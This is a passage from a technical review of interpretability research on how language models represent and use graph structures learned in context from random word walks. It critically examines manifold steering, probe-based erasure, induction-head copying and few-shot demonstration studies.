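Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions across a whole graph in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026). They used a 5×5 grid and a cylinder of 81 words, with 2,048-word walks that never returned immediately to the previous word. For each word, they averaged the layer-28 vectors from contexts ending in that word. They then fitted a smooth curved surface through these averages and replaced the model's final vector with points along a path on the surface.

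As the path moved along a row of the grid, the predictions shifted smoothly from place to place and stayed in the same row. The same happened for columns, and results on the cylinder were similar. When the path was a straight line between two word averages, the predictions tended to jump from one end to the other. Distances along the surface correlated with distances between the model's output probabilities at r = 0.99. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder.

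This control is impressive, but the method supplies much of the order. The researchers fitted the surface using the true grid coordinates and made it pass exactly through every word's average vector. A path along a row therefore passes through the averages of the words in between, in the right order. At each of those points, the model receives something close to the word's normal vector, because the surface lies in a 64-dimensional space, which has room for all the differences among 25 word averages. The model should then make that word's normal predictions, especially since layer 28 is close to the output.

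The points between the averages are more informative, since the model gave sensible mixtures of neighboring predictions there. A useful control would be to fit another surface with the words assigned to the wrong coordinates. If paths on that surface also produced smooth transitions, though in the wrong order, the smoothness would be weak evidence about the model's own map.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) reported an experiment with a better control than jackransome's. The experiment tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on a task that requires more than recalling one move. After reading a walk over fruit names, the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The prompt included up to 32 worked demonstrations, each with its own walk and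 placement of the fruits.

The researchers trained a linear probe to locate information about the graph. The probe is a simple program that finds directions in which neighbors are close together and other pairs are further apart. For most graphs it used two directions. The researchers removed the differences between words along those directions, throughout the walk and at every layer. Because a model can retain the same information in other directions, they trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process. They reported the effect at the twentieth round. For comparison, they made changes of the same size in an equal number of random directions at right angles to the probe's.

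Removing the graph directions generally lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the matched random change did, and this gap was larger with demonstrations than without them. Matsutani and colleagues describe the models' use of the graph representation as still partial. Their control rules out the size of the change as the cause of the extra harm, but they note that removing the directions may also have damaged other information that the task requires.

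The fruits' identities are again a likely example. Neighbor mixing pulls neighbors together in almost any direction that distinguishes the fruits, so the probe could succeed by using such directions. This would also explain how one probe can work for many placements of the fruits, even though jackransome found that the plane of the map changes as the words move.

### What the model may be using

Even in the simple neighbor-mixing formula, a word's position on the map comes partly from the word's own vector. On the ring of ten, the formula multiplies the circular pattern by 1.809. The word's own vector contributes 1 of this and the average of its neighbors contributes 0.809, so about 55% of a word's position comes from the word itself. Removing the plane of the ring therefore removes part of the word's own vector along with the neighbors' contribution.

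In later layers, the layout may also include answers that the model has already found. When induction heads retrieve "bird" and "house" at "apple", they add information about both words to the vector for "apple". This moves "apple" toward its neighbors on the map and makes the model more likely to predict them. Changing the layout at that stage would change the prediction, even if the model never used a word's position on the map to work out its neighbors.

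These tests show that later layers depend partly on directions that contain the layout. In jackransome's experiment, removing three of these directions reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by about a quarter. It is still unclear whether the arrangement itself helps the model find a word's neighbors.

One way to test whether the layout drives the predictions would be to subtract only what the previous-token heads have added to the current word's vector, before the induction heads act. The subtraction would have to be limited to the position where the model makes its prediction, because induction heads need the information about preceding words that is stored at earlier positions. If accuracy hardly fell, the layout that previous-token heads create at the current word would be a byproduct.

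## Tests of whether models can use the learned graph for other tasks

Predicting the next word of a walk is a narrow test, because a model can pass it by copying earlier moves. A model that has learned the graph should also be able to answer other questions about it, such as which word lies two places below "apple". In February 2026, Lepori and colleagues reported that open models mostly fail to answer such questions, even when their representations match the graph well. Later work found that worked demonstrations help, though partly because they make the answers easier to guess.

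Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if it doesn't. A flexibly deployable representation is also deployable in contexts unlike the one that produced it. They concluded that the layouts are largely inert, but their experiments test the causal role only indirectly, because they compare accuracy with the layout and never change the vectors. A model could use the layout and still fail because the task also requires something else, or it could succeed without using the layout.

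### When the walk is in the user's message

Chat models read text in which special markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. Lepori and colleagues used these markers to delay the prediction, with the same Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models as in their replication. In the "prefilled" version, they put the sequence in the model's reply, so the next word came immediately after the last word of the sequence. In the "instruction" version, they put the sequence in the user's message and asked for the next word, so several markers came between the last word and the answer.

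For each model and graph, the experiments used the context length at which the late layers matched the graph best, and tested 1,000 placements of the words. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled version but struggled in the instruction version. The layout of the word representations was equally good in both versions, and lengthening the sequences to 1,500 words did not help.

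So a poor layout can't be the cause of the gap. But the result is as much evidence about copying as about maps. In the prefilled version, an induction head can start directly from the current word. In the instruction version, the model has to answer from a marker, and the marker's vector contains no grid word unless another head moves one there, so copying takes an extra step. A model that relied entirely on induction would probably show the same gap.

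### Two steps down

The other experiment asks for something the walk doesn't directly contain. In what Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, the model reads a walk and then a few pairs of words that follow an unstated rule. Take the grid from earlier:

```
apple   bird    milk    sand
house   opera   plane   sun
car     egg     math    rock
box     mango   phone   code
```

If the rule is "two steps down", the pairs might include apple–car, bird–egg and sun–code. Given "opera", the model should answer "mango". The two words are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't find the answer by copying what followed "opera". Only the example pairs show the rule's direction. Writing "down" in the prompt wouldn't work, because a walk looks the same if the grid is rotated or reflected.

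Lepori and colleagues also tested a move of one step down and, on the 5×5 grid, a move of two steps down and one across. Most prompts had ten example pairs, but prompts for the two-step vertical move on the 4×4 grid had six because that grid has only eight such pairs. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 placements of the words.

All four models did badly. Their best grid results were about 40%, on the 4×4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, a model could reach much of that by naming any neighbor of the word in the question. Lepori and colleagues calculated what this would score:

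| Graph | Naming a random neighbor |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| 4×4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5×5 grid | 31.2% |

A model guessing among a word's neighbors could also skip any neighbor that an example pair had already used as an answer, because no word answers two different questions under these rules. On the 4×4 grid with ten examples, that would raise the average accuracy to about 59%. The models scored 40%, well below what they could have achieved by using only which words were neighbors and not the directions between them.

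To check whether the rule itself was too hard, Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the 4×4 grid. They also tried putting three rounds of walk and examples before the question, all with the same words in the same places, but neither this nor longer walks helped.

### The layout in the example pairs

The layout was weaker in the example pairs, where the models needed to use it, than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues compared the normalized energy of the same words in both places, using 50 new prompts for each model and graph. The energy was higher in the example pairs, which means that words that were neighbors in the graph were relatively further apart there. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were not carrying the layout over to the new task.

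Neighbor mixing predicts the same weakening. In an example pair, the word before "car" is "apple", which is two links away in the graph, and formatting separates the two words. If neighbor mixing produces the layout, the layout should weaken as soon as the walk ends, regardless of how the model uses the graph. The brain studies avoided this problem by showing the pictures in an unrelated order when testing for a map.

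### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues then tested four closed models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. These models date from 2025 and are now several generations old. Each model received a walk of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs for the lines.

Most closed models did much better than the open models on line-shaped graphs, where some got nontrivial accuracy with one-step and two-step rules. Accuracy fell sharply on grids. But both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt spelled out the map, so they could apply the rule.

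The models had also learned a good deal about the grids. Except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, they predicted valid next words well, especially on grids. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though a description counted even if it put every word in the wrong place. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved accuracy but left it well below perfect.

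A grid is harder than a line partly because there are more candidate words. On a line, at most two words are two links away from any given word, while on the 4×4 grid, six are two links away from "opera": apple, milk, car, math, sun and mango. To choose among them, a model has to place the words consistently in rows and columns, or at least compare the question with the examples.

It isn't clear how much the written reasoning helped. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens, the minimum allowed, often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash often raised that model's accuracy, sometimes dramatically for next-word prediction on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations instead of a faulty written analysis, but they couldn't inspect those representations.

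### Demonstrations from other graphs

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues showed that this failure is not inevitable. Their prompts, described in the previous section, put up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question. Unlike the three rounds that Lepori and colleagues tried, each demonstration placed the fruit names differently, so a model couldn't copy an answer from one to another.

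Matsutani and colleagues used the same task, the two-step rule, on every graph. They tested 4×4, 5×5 and 3×5 grids, a 4×4 grid with diagonal links, and a 4×4 torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges join up. They left out lines because a model might succeed on them by copying the word from two positions earlier. For the same reason, they dropped any question whose answer appeared exactly two positions from the word it asked about.

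Demonstrations raised the accuracy of all three Qwen3 models on all five graphs, with diminishing returns as more were added. Models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families also improved. The demonstrations helped even when their graphs had a different shape from the one in the question.

The walks were 48 to 80 words long, compared with up to 1,550 in the earlier study. A 64-word walk takes 63 steps, and the 5×5 grid has 40 edges, so many walks must miss some edges. This makes the condition without demonstrations harder than Lepori and colleagues' version, so low scores in that condition are weaker evidence that the model has a map but doesn't use it.

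#### How much of the gain is guessing

Matsutani and colleagues also shuffled the words of the final walk, which removes the information about which words are neighbors. The Qwen3 models still did nearly as well, so most of their improvement can't have come from the graph.

They traced much of it to elimination. On the 4×4 grid, the six example pairs use twelve words and the question uses one more, which leaves three words, including the answer. Choosing among these at random gives 33%, so Lepori and colleagues' figure of about 40% for this rule is unimpressive. With more demonstrations, models chose one of the three remaining words more often. They also chose correctly among those three more than a third of the time, which elimination alone doesn't explain.

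The table shows how much each piece of knowledge is worth on the 4×4 grid, if a model picks at random among the words it can't rule out:

| What the model knows | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which sixteen words occur | 6% |
| Which words are two links apart | 25% |
| Which words the examples have used | 33% |
| Both of the last two | 80% |

For example, if the question is "opera" and the unused pair is plane–phone, the three remaining words are mango, plane and phone. Only "mango" is two links from "opera", so the model can answer correctly without having learned which way is down. In other cases two or three words are still possible answers, which lowers the average to 80%.

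Larger closed models appear to use this kind of knowledge. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning off or set to low, and allowed only very short answers. GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the final walk clearly hurt the closed models' performance, unlike that of the Qwen3 models, so the closed models were using the walk's order.

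This substantially revises the earlier verdict, because it shows that some 2026 models can use a graph they have just learned for a task other than predicting the walk, and without a long written analysis. They may not be using a map-like layout, since a list of links combined with elimination could also give high scores. A prompt with fewer example pairs, or with wrong answers that are also two links away, would distinguish these explanations. The study also leaves open how these newer models would perform with full reasoning and no demonstrations, the condition in which the 2025 models failed on grids.

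### What demonstrations change inside the model

Demonstrations don't seem to improve the map. Matsutani and colleagues measured how well a probe could distinguish neighbors from other pairs using the vectors in the final walk. The score is the probability that the probe places a random pair of neighbors closer together than a random pair of non-neighbors, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. At layer 20 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the 4×4 grid, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with sixteen. Normalized energy hardly changed either.

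The directions in which the probe found the graph changed as demonstrations were added. At the last layer, the planes for 0 and 16 demonstrations had an overlap of 0.19, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The overlap between the planes for 16 and 32 demonstrations was 0.88. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the graph's representation shifts to directions that later layers can read more easily.

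They also found that demonstrations shift the average vector of all the words in a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe's plane. This is weaker evidence of a move than the low overlap, because almost any direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a given plane, and a shift shared by every word leaves their arrangement unchanged. The move could also be a side effect of using a long prompt, which changes many things about a model's vectors.

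As the number of demonstrations grew, the normalized energy of the fruit names in the example pairs fell, and probes trained on the walk could decode the graph from those names more accurately. Simple mixing with the preceding word can't explain this, because the word before a fruit name in a pair isn't its neighbor in the graph. The models must have carried over some information about the graph from the walk. In the middle and later layers, attention also shifted away from the example pairs and toward the walk.

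#### Is the map still inert?

The erasure experiment described in the previous section is the closest thing to a direct test of inertness. The table shows how much harm the graph and random removals did to the 4-billion-parameter model on the 4×4 grid:

| Directions removed | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random | 0.221 | 0.052 |

(Values are the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. A fall of 0.1 means about 10% less probability.)

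Without demonstrations, removing the graph directions did less harm than the random change in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and graph, as one would expect if the models did not use the map. With sixteen demonstrations, it did more harm than the random change in nine of the 15. Adding demonstrations increased the harm from removing the graph directions relative to the harm from the random change in all 15 combinations, as expected, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

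But much of the shift came from the control, since demonstrations made random changes less harmful in all 15 cases, perhaps because a model with more examples is less easily disrupted. Demonstrations made removing the graph directions more harmful in only eight cases, covering all five graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model but just three of the ten cases for the two smaller models. So the evidence that demonstrations make models rely more on the map is fairly good for the largest model and weak for the others.

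The removal was also incomplete. After twenty rounds, a new probe at layer 20 of the smallest model still scored 0.68 with sixteen demonstrations, down from 0.76. The models may have kept using what was left, so the experiment probably understates how much they depend on information about the graph.

Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations from other "worlds" also helped on visual puzzles, web navigation and the board game Othello, which suggests that the prompting method is useful beyond graphs. But they did their probing and erasure only on the graphs, so these gains don't show that the same change in representations is responsible.

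### Word pairs the model has never seen

Another way to test whether a model does more than copy is to withhold some moves from the walk. Hosseini and colleagues did this with their two-level graph, which has four related words at each position on a hidden 4×4 grid. As explained earlier, Gemma-2-27B still favored the withheld neighbors, but an attention head that treats related words as interchangeable could produce the same result.

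For example, if "rain" is never followed by "dog" in the context, such a head could rely on "snow" having been followed by "dog". This is plausible because Saanum and colleagues list "semantic" and "concept" induction heads among the types others have reported.

Some such generalization must help even when no pairs are withheld, because each word pair appears fewer than three times on average in a context of 2,048 words. The hidden grid has 48 possible moves, and each can appear as any of 16 word pairs, which makes 768 pairs.

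The scoring leaves some doubt too. Hosseini and colleagues describe success as neighbors having higher combined logits than non-neighbors. If the combined score covers all the words in the neighboring groups, it includes words that did follow "rain" in the context. Scoring "dog" alone would be a cleaner test. Giving each place four unrelated words would also help, because the model would have to learn the groups from the walk rather than from pretraining.

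The same study offers a possible reason why models struggle to switch tasks. Hosseini and colleagues measured how sharply the path from one word's vector to the next bends. On grid walks, the path became straighter as the context grew, and its straightness correlated with the logits of true neighbors (r = 0.99 across five context lengths). In question-and-answer tasks such as naming a country's capital, more examples did not straighten the path in the answers. They concluded that models use different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for applying a rule from examples. Adaptive world modeling requires models to do both, one after the other.

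This is only a correlation, because they ran no interventions. Straightness also isn't a measure of the map. They found it mainly in layers 15 to 25, whereas the grid is clearest at layer 44 of 46 in their supplementary plots of the words' average vectors.

### Copying that depends on context

Induction circuits can do more than copy single moves, so a result that such copying can't explain could still come from these circuits rather than a map. Saanum and colleagues tested this with sequences in which the correct next word depends on earlier words. For example, a text might contain many copies of three fixed phrases in shuffled order: "apple bird milk", "bird milk apple" and "milk bird apple". After "milk", the next word is "apple" in one phrase and "bird" in another. On a random walk, either word would be a valid next step, but here the correct prediction depends on which phrase "milk"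 is in. A harder version arranged the phrases into fixed larger units.

Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads in later layers gradually came to attend only to successors from the right phrase, while those in earlier layers attended to all successors alike. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely impaired the largest model's, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

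The late induction heads depended on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads, whose output shows whether the current phrase matches the one before it. One of these, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attended to the preceding token. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to words that had followed earlier occurrences of the current word, but largely lost the ability to select the ones from the right phrase.

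Previous-token heads can therefore pass along more than the identity of one word. If several act in successive layers, they can move information from further back forward a step at a time. In graph tracing, this could blend information about words two or more links away into a word's representation, and removing these heads could damage more than simple copying. But in Saanum and colleagues' tests, the correct phrase had always appeared before, so their circuit doesn't explain how a model would predict a pair that had never appeared.

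### Links stated in words

Models are much better at combining relations when the text states them. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models two facts about three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about an unstated relation. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They did as well with random three-letter names, so they weren't relying on familiar names.

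Qin and colleagues then asked whether models work out everyone's place in the family while reading or combine the facts only when a question requires it. They ran a model on the text above and on an altered version that began "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They then copied the vectors for the second fact from the altered text into the original. If the model had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice, the copied vectors should have made it answer "sister".

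The models generally still treated Carol as a granddaughter. The vectors for the second fact mostly stored the link between Beth and Carol, and the models combined it with the first link when answering the question. The exceptions were mainly in family trees, where answers moved toward the altered text. Age comparisons and other relations gave similar results.

So a model can answer a two-step question from separate links, without placing everything on a common map. The closed models may do this on grids, although sixteen words and 24 edges are a much larger problem than three people and two facts. The links in a walk are also unlabeled. A model can tell from "has daughter" which way the relation runs, but it can't tell from "apple house" whether the step went down or across. Giving the coordinates supplies that information, which would help explain why models do so much better with them.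 Adding direction labels to the walk, without coordinates, would show how much of the difficulty comes from having to infer directions.
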